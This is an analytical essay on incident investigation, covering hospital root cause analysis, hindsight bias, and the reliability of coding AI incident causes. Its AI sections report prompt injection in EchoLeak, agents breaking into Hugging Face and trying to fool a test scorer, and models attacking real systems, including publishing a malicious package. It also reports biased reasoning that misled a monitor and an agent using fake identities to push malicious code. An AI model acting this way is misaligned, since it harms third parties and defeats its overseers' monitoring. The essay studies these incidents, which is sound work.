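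### Evidence on corrective actions

Researchers who study the results of hospital analyses usually grade the recommendations. *Do patient safety incident investigations align with systems thinking* (2025) explains a widely used scale from the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Strong actions depend little on people changing their behaviour. One example is altering an electronic form so that only a sufficiently senior doctor can authorise changes to the criteria for an emergency call. Medium actions change policies or standardise communication. Weak actions, such as training, rely on people to remember and comply.

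The largest set of recommendations cited here with published grades comes from Victoria, Australia. *Are root cause analyses recommendations effective and sustainable* covers 227 analyses from 2010 to 2015, with 1,137 recommendations. An expert graded 8 percent as strong, 44 percent as medium and 48 percent as weak, and 31 of the analyses made only weak recommendations. *Our first review* (Kwok, Mah and Pang, 2020) examined reports from 43 public hospitals and institutes in Hong Kong over two years. Of the recommendations in 214 reports, 2 percent were strong, 15 percent medium and 82 percent weak. The difference may partly reflect how strictly the graders applied the scale.

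Kellogg and colleagues reviewed all 302 root cause analyses that their American hospital conducted from 2001 to 2008. Only 106 proposed solutions. Those 106 contained 499 proposals, or 4.7 per analysis (the paper's abstract gives 731, which does not fit that average). Training made up 20 percent of the proposals, changes to a process 20 percent and reinforcement of existing policy 15 percent. Changes to the physical environment or to computer systems, which come closer to removing a hazard, together made up 9 percent.

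One team investigated a sponge left inside a patient and concluded that the hospital's counting policy was "effective as written despite this occurrence". The team cited human error and proposed re-emphasising the policy at staff meetings. Over the eight years, the hospital analysed 25 cases of objects left inside patients and nine cases of wrong-site procedures or similar errors.

Kellogg and colleagues attribute these repeats to the quality of the solutions, which is plausible but hard to establish from one hospital. Surgeons there left an object behind about three times a year in about 35,000 operations, or roughly once in 11,000. With so few cases, even a real fall by a third would be difficult to distinguish from chance. The study also lacked a comparable hospital that did not use the analyses.

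Better evidence on recurrence is scarce. *Exploring the "Black Box" of Recommendation Generation* (2023) reviews 11 studies, none of which had comprehensive data on whether incidents happened again. Only the study by Kellogg and colleagues reported repeats despite several investigations. In another, local managers considered 84 percent of 277 completed actions an improvement, but they were judging changes at their own hospitals. According to *Grading recommendations for enhanced patient safety in sentinel event analysis* (2024), most Dutch hospital executives in one survey acknowledged that serious events recur. Root cause analysis could still have a modest benefit, because a hospital can have fewer accidents and still have some of the same kind.

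The grades are predictions of how well the recommendations will work. Peerally and Dixon-Woods point out that nobody has properly evaluated the hierarchy of risk controls in health care, although other industries recommend it widely. The studies support the claim that hospital teams mostly recommend what safety engineers expect to work badly, but they are much weaker evidence of how many accidents the analyses prevented.

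### Reform or replacement

Defenders of root cause analysis accept much of this evidence but blame poor execution. Patient Safety Solutions' *Action Plan Strength in RCA's* (2012), part of an advice series for hospitals, calls the method "probably the most important learning tool" for an organisation with a good safety culture. It urges hospitals to also analyse near misses, and to check whether each action was carried out, whether it worked, and whether it had unintended effects. In a later response to the two 2017 papers, Patient Safety Solutions strongly agreed that action plans are often badly designed or implemented. Neglect of this stage extends beyond hospitals. *The context and habits of accident investigation practices*, a survey of 108 Swedish investigators in health care, transport, nuclear power and rescue services, found that they spent little time on recommendations and had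 little support for them.

The main attempt at reform is RCA2, or "root cause analysis and actions", which the US National Patient Safety Foundation published in 2015. Teams that find a human error must also look for what preceded it. Each analysis should lead to at least one action of strong or intermediate strength, with a measure of whether it worked. The approach remains in use. *After Your Root Cause Analysis Tip Sheet* (2025), from ASHRM, the American society for health care risk managers, tells hospitals to consult the hierarchy of actions, hold a follow-up meeting within 60 days of the final analysis meeting, and confirm 12 to 18 months of sustained adherence.

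These rules directly address the weak remedies and poor follow-up. Wolf, Gorman and colleagues, in *Implementing Root Cause Analysis and Action*, describe a seven-hospital system in Virginia that added human-factors principles to the process so that remedies would suit what people can realistically do. Training may also help. *Improved quality of recommendations after sentinel event analysis* (2025) reports better recommendations after participants at a patient safety conference learned to use a grading tool, though a conference exercise cannot show whether patients became safer.

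The findings of a systems analysis can be too diffuse to act on. Wrigstad and colleagues suggest that the Swedish investigators could have asked how the shortage of intensive care beds arose, and in what political environment. These are good questions for a health ministry, but a hospital that has to prevent another death next month would get more from a rule that staff pass on the pacemaker setting when they transfer a patient. A broad analysis also takes time, and no study described here shows that it prevents more accidents than a well-run root cause analysis.

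In 2022 NHS England, which runs the country's health service, replaced its 2015 rules for serious incidents with the Patient Safety Incident Response Framework. Hospitals no longer have to carry out a root cause analysis whenever an event passes a fixed threshold of seriousness. They plan which kinds of event to investigate fully, use shorter reviews for others, and can study similar events together. Some events, such as deaths probably due to problems in care, still require a full investigation. The framework favours methods that examine the whole system of work. It also gives hospitals more discretion, so a change in the number of investigations would be poor evidence of a change in safety.

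### What carries over to AI incidents

Ezell and colleagues draw on accident investigation in their framework, which they apply to EchoLeak, a vulnerability in the Microsoft 365 Copilot assistant that researchers reported in 2025. An email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data without any action by the user.

A coder could label this "prompt injection" and stop there. The label is familiar and suggests a known remedy, better filtering, so it fits Rasmussen's description of a stopping point. Ezell and colleagues look further, at the software around the model, which failed to catch the malicious text coming in and the confidential data going out. The model itself may have misclassified the hidden commands as the user's request, or it may have correctly identified their source and followed them anyway. These errors need different fixes, and Microsoft's public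 advisories do not contain enough information to tell them apart.

The questions asked in a systems analysis therefore apply to AI incidents, but they are harder to answer. A hospital team can ask a nurse what the monitor displayed. Someone coding an AI incident from a news article has only the article, so working through every level of a control diagram will mostly produce guesses. It would be better to record "unknown" where the article lacks the information.

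The problem of self-investigation applies to AI incidents almost unchanged. Ezell and colleagues observe that AI developers may not use the best methods of causal analysis and have poor incentives to share some of their findings. Outside coders don't face the internal politics that hospital investigators do, but they still depend on the developer's account, much as the Swedish authorities depended on the hospital's.

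AI investigators could have the advantage of better records. In the Swedish case, about six months after the death, staff told investigators that they had noticed no alarms, but the manufacturer's files showed that someone had silenced four "red alarms" at the control centre. An AI agent's log could settle many such questions if it still exists. Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years after a detected policy violation, while some approved customers of Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements under which the companies stored nothing. An investigator who arrived after six months might find no log.

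Theories of human error need more care when applied to AI. Ezell and colleagues write of "cognitive errors" without assuming that an agent thinks like a person. The hospital ranking of remedies may not transfer either. Training is a weak remedy for staff because people forget and leave, whereas retraining a model changes every copy of it. But retraining can also cause risk migration, and Ezell and colleagues cite evidence that some edits to a model make it worse at unrelated tests.

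Reminders may also work better on AI agents than on nurses. In the experiment by Ying and colleagues, keeping the agent's restrictions in its summary served as a reminder and prevented most losses of control in one set of tasks and all of them in another.

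## Hindsight and revised explanations

Accident investigators and the people who code their reports nearly always know how an event ended before they start work. This can distort their judgement in two ways. Hindsight bias is the tendency of people who know an outcome to judge it more predictable than it was. Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by its result instead of by what the decision-maker knew at the time.

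Suppose a doctor goes ahead with a heart operation that kills 8 percent of patients, and the patient dies. A reviewer who insists the doctor should have seen the death coming shows hindsight bias. One who accepts that the risk was 8 percent, but judges the decision more harshly than they would have if the patient had lived, shows outcome bias.

### Experiments on outcome knowledge

Baruch Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975) is the classic demonstration of hindsight bias. Students read short accounts of obscure events, including a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and estimated the probability of four possible endings. Students who had read no ending gave a British victory a 34 percent chance on average, compared with 57 percent among those who had read that the British won. The students' views of which details mattered also shifted to fit the ending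 they had read. In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as if they did not know the ending, and the bias remained. Chen, Kwan and colleagues repeated that experiment with 890 people in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (2021) and found an average effect of 0.6 standard deviations.

The heart operation example comes from *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), in which Jonathan Baron and John Hershey report five studies. In the first, 20 undergraduates rated the thinking behind medical decisions and gambles. They knew everything relevant that the decision-maker had known, yet they rated the same decision more highly when it turned out well. In the later studies, most participants who were asked said that outcomes should not count, but their ratings still depended on them. In *Outcomes affect evaluations of decision quality* (2023), Aiyer, Kam and colleagues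 repeated the first study with 692 online participants and again found a clear effect.

Experts, too, can judge the same care more harshly when the outcome is worse. For *Effect of Outcome on Physician Judgments of Appropriateness of Care* (1991), Caplan, Posner and Cheney asked 112 anaesthetists to review 21 cases in which a patient had come to harm. Each case had two versions that described identical care, one with a temporary injury and one with a permanent injury, and each anaesthetist saw only one version. Changing a temporary injury to a permanent one lowered the proportion of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points, and changing a permanent injury to a temporary one raised it by 28 points. The effect was statistically significant in 15 of the 21 cases.

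The two biases can also reinforce each other. *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias* (Kneer and Skoczeń, 2023) reports ten experiments with 2,043 participants. People who read about a harmful outcome judged that the harm had been more probable all along, and therefore saw more negligence and assigned more blame.

Learning from a result is sometimes reasonable. Someone who knows little about how a company tests its software, for example, can justifiably think worse of the tests after a disaster. Baron and Hershey ruled out this justification by giving participants all the relevant information, but people who classify AI incidents seldom have that much. When outcomes influence their labels, some of that influence will be legitimate inference, but it is hard to tell how much.

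### How outcome knowledge enters incident coding

Warnings are easier to recognise after a disaster. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on before its agents broke into Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform, in July. OpenAI's technical report gives the dates. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed agents using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about suspicious network activity. Staff traced the activity to a cybersecurity evaluation and advised that the run did not need to be stopped.

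A reader who knows about the breach sees these events as steps towards it. The staff on duty on 27 June saw an alert from an evaluation that was supposed to involve hacking. To judge their decision fairly, a reviewer would need to know how many similar alerts had turned out to be harmless.

OpenAI writes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response "with the benefit of hindsight". This is fairer to the staff on duty in June than to those who approved restarting the evaluations in July. On 5 July, OpenAI's responders found that someone or something had gained administrator-level control of an internal software repository, which would have been alarming whatever happened next. OpenAI took the repository offline and made repairs, but it restarted the evaluations on 7 July, and the agents set up a new message board the next day.

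Accounts of an incident also tend to leave out the choices people didn't make. In the invented case of the deleted customer records, the engineer approved the agent's request without reading it closely. If the address had been right, the same approval would have saved her a minute and nobody would have called it hasty. A report on the deletion is unlikely to mention forty earlier requests she had approved just as quickly without trouble, so its reader sees only one choice, with an obvious right answer.

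Severe harm also makes people look harder for someone to blame. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, an agent invented several identities to persuade a volunteer software maintainer to accept malicious code. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) reports that the maintainer prevented the harm by refusing the code. If the maintainer had accepted it, reviewers would probably have judged the same precautions by the institute much more harshly.

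This could create a false pattern in a large collection. If coders judge as Caplan's anaesthetists did, the severity of the harm may make the oversight look poor, and they may record "inadequate oversight" more often in severe incidents than in mild ones. An analyst might then mistakenly conclude that poor oversight makes incidents worse.

### Anthropic's revised explanation

Even the organisation with the best access to an incident can change its mind about the cause. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic searched the records of its own cybersecurity evaluations, in which a Claude model tries to break into a fictional company's computer and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes three cases in which models broke into the systems of real organisations. The models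 were told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

In one case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the main public repository for Python packages. Fifteen real systems installed it. The model had considered early on that this would be a real attack if the internet was real, but decided it was in a simulation.

Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that surrounds a model and connects it to its tools. The models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that the systems they attacked were simulated. Anthropic added that the lengths to which Mythos 5 went fell short of ideal behaviour whatever the model believed. The next day, Fortune (2026) reported that the company described the incidents as more of an operational failure.

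A later post, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, took a partly different view. It attributed the incidents to a failure of operational security and to two problems with the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions. In September, Anthropic published a full alignment assessment.

| Question | 30 July | September |
|---|---|---|
| Who carried out the attacks? | Three Claude models | The same three, plus an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in a newly found fourth incident |
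| What was wrong with the test environment? | Internet access left open by mistake | The same |
| Why did Mythos 5 continue? | It believed it was in a simulation | Its reasoning was biased towards that conclusion, and it was reckless |
| Why did Opus 4.7 continue? | It assumed that a real company was part of the exercise | The same, but Anthropic now called this reckless because the model hardly ever questioned the assumption |
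| Why did an internal research model stop? | It realised that its target was real, an encouraging sign | The same, but stopping may have been lucky, since it rarely stopped when Anthropic replayed the situation |

The claim about a bias towards simulation applies to Mythos 5 and the research model, but not to Opus 4.7, which recognised that a company was real and attacked it anyway. Anthropic had already reported this in July.

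The strongest evidence of bias comes from a test in which Anthropic took the responses Mythos 5 had received from other systems during the incident and showed them to separate copies of the model, one at a time and without context. The copies judged 79 percent of the responses to be signs of a real system, whereas Mythos 5 had clearly drawn that conclusion about 1 percent of the time during the incident. For the period in which the research model was debating whether the internet was real, the corresponding figures were 66 and 31 percent. Anthropic also altered parts of the records and let the models continue from there. It examined the models' internal activity as well, but considers those results inconclusive on their own.

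The comparison probably overstates the bias, because the copies had not read the instruction that there was no internet access. That instruction gave the original model a reason to expect a simulation. This difference seems unlikely to explain a gap as wide as the one for Mythos 5, which also never systematically tested whether the internet was real.

Anthropic's assessors were themselves exposed to hindsight bias. They knew the internet was real, so the evidence for this would have looked obvious to them. The comparison partly protects against this bias because the copies judged each response without knowing whether the internet was real.

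The September assessment kept the operational explanation. Anthropic still believes that the incidents would not have happened if the test environment had been isolated as intended. Under the but-for test, the open connection remained a cause, and the models' reasoning was added as a second. Anthropic did withdraw its ranking of the two causes and its claim that the models' belief had been reasonable.

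A database that allowed one cause per incident would have had to change its label from "operational failure" to something like "misalignment", even though the known facts about the attacks had not changed. A coder who had relied on the Fortune article and never returned to the case would still have the July explanation. Causal labels would be easier to interpret if each one included the date and source of the explanation it was based on.

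The new explanation is also incomplete. "Biased reasoning" describes what the model did in more detail than "misalignment", but it does not explain why Mythos 5 did it more than other recent models. Anthropic searched its training data for the origin of this reasoning and found no definite root cause.

### Written reasoning as testimony

Anthropic explained that its mistake was making strong claims about what Claude believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed". Current models usually write out their reasoning before they act. This text is very useful to investigators because few other records contain any evidence of purpose. But a model produces its reasoning in much the same way as its other text, and the reasoning may omit whatever determined the action.

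Chen, Benton and colleagues tested whether models' stated reasoning reveals what influenced their answers in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with hints about the answer, such as a note that a professor favoured one option, and looked at the cases in which the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 percent of these cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39 percent. In the rest, a reader would have found a plausible argument for the answer but no mention of the hint.

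It is safer to follow Lemieux and Abouzeid and treat written reasoning as testimony, an account that an agent gives of its conduct. As with a human witness, the answer can depend on the audience and the question. When Anthropic interrupted the record of the Mythos 5 incident to ask whether the model's actions could do real harm, the model acknowledged that they could in 13 percent of answers. This rose to 27 percent when the question was described as a private note that the operators would not read. When the model admitted some chance of harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it retreated from the admission 56 percent of the time.

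Testimony can also mislead an investigator who has no other information. Anthropic used an automated monitor to check the record of the Mythos 5 incident for dangerous behaviour. The monitor flagged about 1 percent of the model's actions when the record included the model's reasoning, in which it repeatedly insisted that everything was simulated, and about 50 percent when the reasoning was removed. The monitor seems to have accepted the model's statements, much as Anthropic had in July.

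The reasoning is still useful evidence. Anthropic trusts it more than examinations of a model's internal activity, partly because researchers have more experience interpreting it. It is stronger evidence when the model's behaviour is consistent with it. The research model wrote that it was unsure whether the internet was real, and it also ran tests to find out. Mythos 5 wrote that it was confident and then tried to find cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number, which it would have had little reason to do in a simulation.

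### Three accounts of the Hugging Face intrusion

The agents' purpose is also disputed in the Hugging Face case, although nobody doubts that OpenAI's agents carried out the attack. The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent proves that it has broken into a program by submitting a secret code, or "flag". Hugging Face, OpenAI and METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, have each given an account of what the agents were trying to do.

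Hugging Face worked mainly from records of what the agents did. According to the security company HiddenLayer, Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions from its own logs and others it recovered. Hugging Face concluded that the agents had inferred it might have the test's solutions and had tried to steal them to cheat.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files they exchanged. It concludes that most agents wanted to know how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it, because they believed it would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained by an unintended route.

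OpenAI, which had the transcripts and the models' training records, has described the agents' purpose in two ways. In its technical report, OpenAI wrote that the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online". iTnews' *Paranoid OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face to hide benchmark cheating* reports that OpenAI also called the episode a "failed metagame", because the agents were trying to get past a check that the scorer did not have. The second description is close to METR's.

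Judging by METR's figures, the accounts differ less than they seem to. METR looked at 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour. In their reasoning, 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or in records of other agents' attempts, so at least 86 showed both. METR estimated that the main motive was the scorer for around 60 percent of the agents and solutions or records for roughly 30 percent. The dispute is largely about which of two motives to put first, much like choosing a root cause.

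The agents' behaviour gives some support to METR's ranking. Within hours of setting up their message board, they found a way to produce the correct flag for any task. Many were also convinced that their own task was impossible. An agent in that position would have more reason to check whether the scorer will accept its flag than to steal an answer. The logs that Hugging Face relied on would show agents searching for test materials whether they wanted to steal answers or to learn what the scorer accepts.

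METR's percentages are much less reliable than its general conclusion. Copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, read the transcripts and assigned the motives. METR had no time to check these labels in detail, but it found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and could not rule out deliberate deception. At least 96 of the transcripts also contained outputs that agents had falsified, though all those METR found were obvious, small-scale tests.

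Prevention depends on which motive was the main one. If agents were mainly trying to get answers, keeping solutions away from them would help. If they were mainly trying to fool a scorer, a developer might achieve more by explaining how the scoring works or by letting agents report that a task is impossible.

### Whose account it is

A developer that explains its own incident has an interest in which cause it names, because an operational failure sounds easier to fix than a problem with the model it sells. In July, Anthropic followed its explanation with a list of differences between its incidents and OpenAI's. One was that Anthropic's models had used an open connection, while OpenAI's had broken out.

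In its technical report, OpenAI called the impossible tasks, persistence and messages it blamed for the Hugging Face breach a "rare and unexpected confluence of events". The breach looks less like bad luck given that the same report describes how training had sometimes rewarded models for exploiting their surroundings, and how this behaviour became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved.

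These interests are a reason to check an account, but not to reject it. OpenAI itself published the evidence about training, and Anthropic replaced a flattering explanation with a less flattering one within six weeks. Time pressure may explain the July mistake just as well as self-interest does, since Anthropic says it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly.

Other parties have interests too. A victim may prefer an explanation that draws attention to the attacker rather than to its own defences. METR acknowledges that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outside investigators affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its conclusions.

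### Which remedies have evidence behind them

**Coding without knowing the outcome** removes the source of both biases. Caplan's results suggest that hiding the severity of an injury would change many reviewers' ratings, although the study compared two outcomes and reviewers were always told one of them. The method suits judgements about conduct. An editor could give a coder the alert of 27 June and the information available that day, and ask whether stopping the evaluation was necessary. The editor would have to mix in alerts after which nothing went wrong, so that the coder couldn't guess that disaster followed.

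Blinding coders to the outcome is less useful when they have to find a mechanism, because they can't explain why a database disappeared without knowing that it did. Nobody seems to have tested blinding on people who code AI incidents.

**Writing down rival explanations first** has better experimental support. In *Eliminating the Hindsight Bias* (1988), Arkes, Faust and colleagues gave 194 neuropsychologists a case history with three possible diagnoses. Some learned which diagnosis was supposedly correct and then estimated how likely they would have thought it beforehand. Fewer of this group showed hindsight bias if they had to write down one reason for each diagnosis.

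Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker found in *When Debiasing Backfires* (2002) that people who tried to list ten ways an event could have ended differently showed more hindsight bias than people who listed two. The difficulty of thinking of ten probably made the alternatives seem far-fetched. An incident form that asked for two or three serious alternative explanations would fit this evidence. In Anthropic's case, the list might have been "the model believed it was in a simulation", "the model was looking for reasons to continue" and "the model did not care". Anthropic would then have had to state in the July report what evidence distinguished them.

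Lemieux and Abouzeid propose two separate ratings, one for confidence that an AI agent carried out an action and one for confidence in the stated cause. Confidence in the cause can be high only if there is a controlled comparison or independent corroboration. They applied the ratings to 16 groups of events from 2026. Confidence in the actor was high throughout for 13 groups. Confidence in the cause was high for only one, a set of economic experiments in which AI pricing agents colluded.

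They rated both the Anthropic and the Hugging Face incidents "high" for the actor and "medium" for the cause. These separate ratings capture what happened to Anthropic's explanation better than a single confidence score could. However, they made the ratings after Anthropic had revised its account, so the case does not show that the method would have identified a weak explanation in July. A proper test would be to rate new explanations as they appear and check whether those with low ratings are revised more often.

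Coders can also leave motive out of the basic record, so that a later dispute about purpose would not affect it. Bouke, for example, counts an action as out of scope if it targets something outside the permitted set, whatever the agent intended.

**Outside review** does more to counter bias from a developer's interests than bias from hindsight, because the reviewers also know what happened. In the Hugging Face case, METR's review added evidence about motive that the victim did not have, but the terms of the review limited what it could cover and publish. OpenAI chose the dates that METR could investigate and could remove non-public information from the report. The two organisations agreed on a list of questions that did not include how the behaviour had arisen in training. METR says that the report notes any removal that was important to its conclusions.

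The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the findings. Anthropic has since signed an agreement for METR to investigate its four incidents, initially for eight weeks, with access to staff and to transcripts from outside the incident period. No study has yet compared outside reviewers' explanations with developers' across many incidents, so the case for outside review is based on a few examples and on developers' obvious conflict of interest.

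## Disagreement between coders

Two careful people can read the same account of an incident and name different causes. Researchers measure how often this happens by having two coders label the same incidents separately, then comparing the labels. If the labels often differ, a finding about causes may depend on who did the coding.

### Percentage agreement and kappa

The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of incidents to which both coders gave the same label. Suppose two coders read 20 reports and decide whether the main cause of each incident was the AI system or a person:

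| | Coder B: AI | Coder B: human | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: AI | 11 | 3 | 14 |
| Coder A: human | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Total | 14 | 6 | 20 |

The two coders agree on 14 of the 20 incidents, or 70 percent. Much of that agreement could be due to chance. Two coders who each picked "AI" at random 70 percent of the time would both pick it for 49 percent of incidents and both pick "human" for 9 percent, so they would agree 58 percent of the time.

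Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*P*<sub>o</sub> − *P*<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − *P*<sub>e</sub>)

*P*<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement and *P*<sub>e</sub> is the agreement expected by chance. Here κ is (0.70 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.29, so the coders got about 29 percent of the way from chance to perfect agreement. This estimate is rough because there are only 20 incidents. An approximate 95 percent confidence interval runs from −0.19, slightly worse than chance, to 0.76.

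A common scale labels kappa values from 0.21 to 0.40 "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". These labels are only a convention. A kappa of 0.7 may be high enough to show that one cause is far more common than another, but too low to rank two causes that are nearly equally common.

Kappa and percentage agreement can also rank the same labels in opposite orders. Wang and colleagues had a language model relabel the 72 incidents in their catalogue that had caused real-world harm, without seeing the existing labels. It matched the existing label on whether there was an attacker in 66 incidents and on the root cause in 55, but kappa was slightly lower for the attacker (0.68) than for the root cause (0.70). Because most of these incidents had no attacker, the two sets of attacker labels would have matched about 74 percent of the time by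 chance, compared with about 21 percent for root causes.

Any agreement figure also depends on how fine the coding categories are. The aviation scheme that Ezell and colleagues drew on, the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), has four levels of causes, each divided into narrower categories. Two coders might both blame supervision for a crash, one because a manager planned an unsuitable flight and the other because a manager ignored a known fault. They agree on the level but not the category. A kappa for HFACS, or for any layered scheme, is hard to interpret without knowing whether it measures agreement on levels or on categories.

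### The MIT pilot study

The MIT AI Risk Repository tested its tracker's labels in a small study published in June 2026. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research read the reports on ten incidents from the AIID. The sample included one incident from each of MIT's seven domains of risk, and one more from each of the three commonest domains. The reviewers worked separately and labelled each incident under five taxonomies:

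- the severity of the harm, rated for ten types of harm;
- the risk level under the EU AI Act;
- the causal taxonomy of entity, intent and timing;
- the domain of risk;
- the subdomain, with 24 categories.

The coders discussed their disagreements and settled on a consensus label for each rating. Eight language models labelled the same incidents, and the team compared the models' labels with the consensus.

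Severity and EU risk level have ordered categories, so the team used a weighted kappa that penalises each disagreement by the square of its size. A rating of 1 against a rating of 4 counts nine times as heavily as a 2 against a 3. Two expert reviewers with the same reports and instructions agreed with each other only modestly on severity (kappa 0.31) and more closely on EU risk level (0.56). The MIT AI Risk Repository suggests that differences in experience, incomplete reports and the judgement that these taxonomies require all contributed to the disagreement.

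For the other three taxonomies, the team counted exact matches. On causal labels, every model matched the consensus clearly more often than the reviewers matched each other. On the domain, most models were close to the reviewers' level, and on the subdomain, those that fell short missed it by about one incident. EU risk level was much harder. Four of the eight models had a negative kappa, which means they agreed with the consensus less than random ratings would have.

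The good result on causal labels is weaker than it looks, because some exact matches occur by chance. The most common labels, "AI", "unintentional" and "after deployment", apply to 71, 57 and 97 percent of the AIID's labelled incidents. If the ten incidents had the same mix, a program that always gave these three labels would have matched about 75 percent of the causal labels. The timing field contributes the most to this figure.

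The sample was also tiny. Each incident received three causal labels, but the resulting 30 comparisons still came from only ten incidents. For the taxonomies with one label per incident, changing one label moves the score by 10 percentage points. A coder who matched on 7 of 10 incidents could plausibly have a true match rate anywhere between about 40 and 90 percent. The team therefore treated differences of one or two incidents as noise.

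### Whether the models matched the experts

The MIT team measured each model's agreement with the consensus, but its human baseline was one reviewer's agreement with the other. Matching a consensus is usually easier than matching a single reviewer.

If two reviewers agree on a share *p* of the labels, and they settle each dispute by adopting one of their two answers, both match the consensus on the share *p*. For the remaining 1 − *p*, exactly one of them matches it. Their average agreement with the consensus is therefore

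*p* + (1 − *p*) / 2 = (1 + *p*) / 2

With *p* at 70 percent, the average reviewer matches the consensus 85 percent of the time. A model that matched it 80 percent of the time would beat the 70 percent baseline but still do worse than the average reviewer.

This higher bar is somewhat unfair to the model, because the reviewers helped write the consensus and the model did not. A better comparison would be a third person who took no part in the discussion. Suppose there are two categories and each person is independently right 80 percent of the time. The first two reviewers agree on 68 percent of labels. If their discussion always finds the right answer when they differ, the consensus is right 96 percent of the time, and the third person matches it about 78 percent of the time. A model that matched it 72 percent of the time would exceed the 68 percent baseline but be less accurate than any of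 the three people.

If the discussion is no better than a coin toss, the consensus is only as accurate as one reviewer, and the third reviewer matches it 68 percent of the time. On these assumptions, MIT's baseline is right only if the discussion did not improve the labels. The models' lead on causal labels may be large enough to hold up under a stricter comparison, but testing this would require a third reviewer.

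The team also tuned the instructions on the same ten incidents. It asked Claude Opus 4.6 to read the models' explanations of their EU risk ratings, particularly those that differed from the consensus, and to propose five clarifications. The team tested these separately and together, and Opus 4.6 with all five matched or exceeded the reviewers' baseline on every taxonomy. Some of the clarifications may well be real improvements, but choosing the best of several models and prompts on ten incidents also favors whichever combination happens to suit those ten. MIT's plan to keep a separate set of human-reviewed incidents for later checks is the right remedy.

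The same problem affects *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (2026), in which coders identified the work tks that AI had been used for in each incident. Two researchers agreed with a kappa of 0.89, and a language model agreed with their consensus at 0.76. The researchers then refined the prompt and reran the model on the same 100 incidents, and kappa rose to 0.97. The model now appeared better than a human coder instead of worse, but it had not been tested on any new incidents.

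On its website, the MIT AI Risk Repository says the tracker agrees with expert consensus about as well as two independent experts agree with each other. For severity, the kappa between two experts was 0.31. The repository also advises readers to treat trends in the labels as indicative and to check them by other means. One such trend is the rising share of incidents that the model labels as intentional. MIT plans to relabel the whole database with an updated model and prompts. This would prevent a change of model from creating a false trend, but it could also alter the trends already published.

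Language models have an advantage in repeatability. When the MIT team ran each model three times on the same incidents, Opus 4.6 gave consistent ratings 94 percent of the time on average, compared with 69 percent for Haiku 4.5, the least consistent model. However, a model can repeat the same mistake on every run, so running one model three times does not replace using three coders.

### What lies behind high agreement

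Some studies of AI failures report much better agreement than MIT's reviewers achieved. Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, classified 156 serious incidents in a Microsoft service that runs AI models for customers. Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, sorted 50 failures of deployed AI systems, 14 of them composites built from anonymised company cases, into six classes. Wang and colleagues labelled the 253 agent incidents in their catalogue.

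| Study | Coders | What they had to go on | Incidents compared | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Two language models | A summary of each report | 253 | 0.65 to 0.88, depending on the label |
| Ranganathan and colleagues | Engineers who ran the service | Internal reports, logs and a rulebook | 31 | 0.89 |
| Bajaj | Bajaj and an outside engineer | Class definitions and written descriptions | 20 | 1.00 |

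The Microsoft engineers had by far the best evidence, because they could read detailed reports written after each incident and check them against the service's own records. Before the main coding began, two people labelled about a fifth of the incidents with a draft rulebook, discussed their disagreements and revised the rules. The coding scheme had only four broad categories, including infrastructure failures and model configuration failures.

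Ranganathan and colleagues' kappa of 0.89 has a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.75 to 1.00. They put the raw agreement at about 90 percent, but given how common each category was, that kappa implies closer to 94 percent, or 29 of the 31 incidents. One more disagreement would have lowered kappa to about 0.83.

Their rulebook also told coders to choose the factor that appeared first in the incident summary when several had contributed. This made agreement easier, but the order of factors in a summary has little to do with causes. Two coders can follow the rule and still disagree about which factor mattered most, and the summary's writer has in effect chosen the cause. Wang and colleagues' rule of taking the cause closest to the agent's decision has a better rationale, but it also replaces a difficult judgement with a simpler one.

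*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) reports an even higher kappa of 0.93 for root causes. Two of its authors labelled the incidents in several rounds and then adopted the best result. Repeated rounds help improve a codebook, but the best of several scores tends to overstate how well the coders would agree on new incidents.

Bajaj's perfect agreement score is based on 20 incidents. If they were a random sample, a true agreement rate as low as 83 percent, or a kappa of about 0.79, would be compatible with this result. The outside engineer labelled the incidents independently, using the class definitions and incident descriptions without examples or access to Bajaj's labels. However, both coders relied on the same short descriptions. A simple keyword-search program that Bajaj wrote assigned the same class as Bajaj to 49 of the 50 failures based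 on these descriptions. A high score was expected because Bajaj developed the keywords on those same failures, but the result still suggests that the descriptions contained wording that indicated the class.

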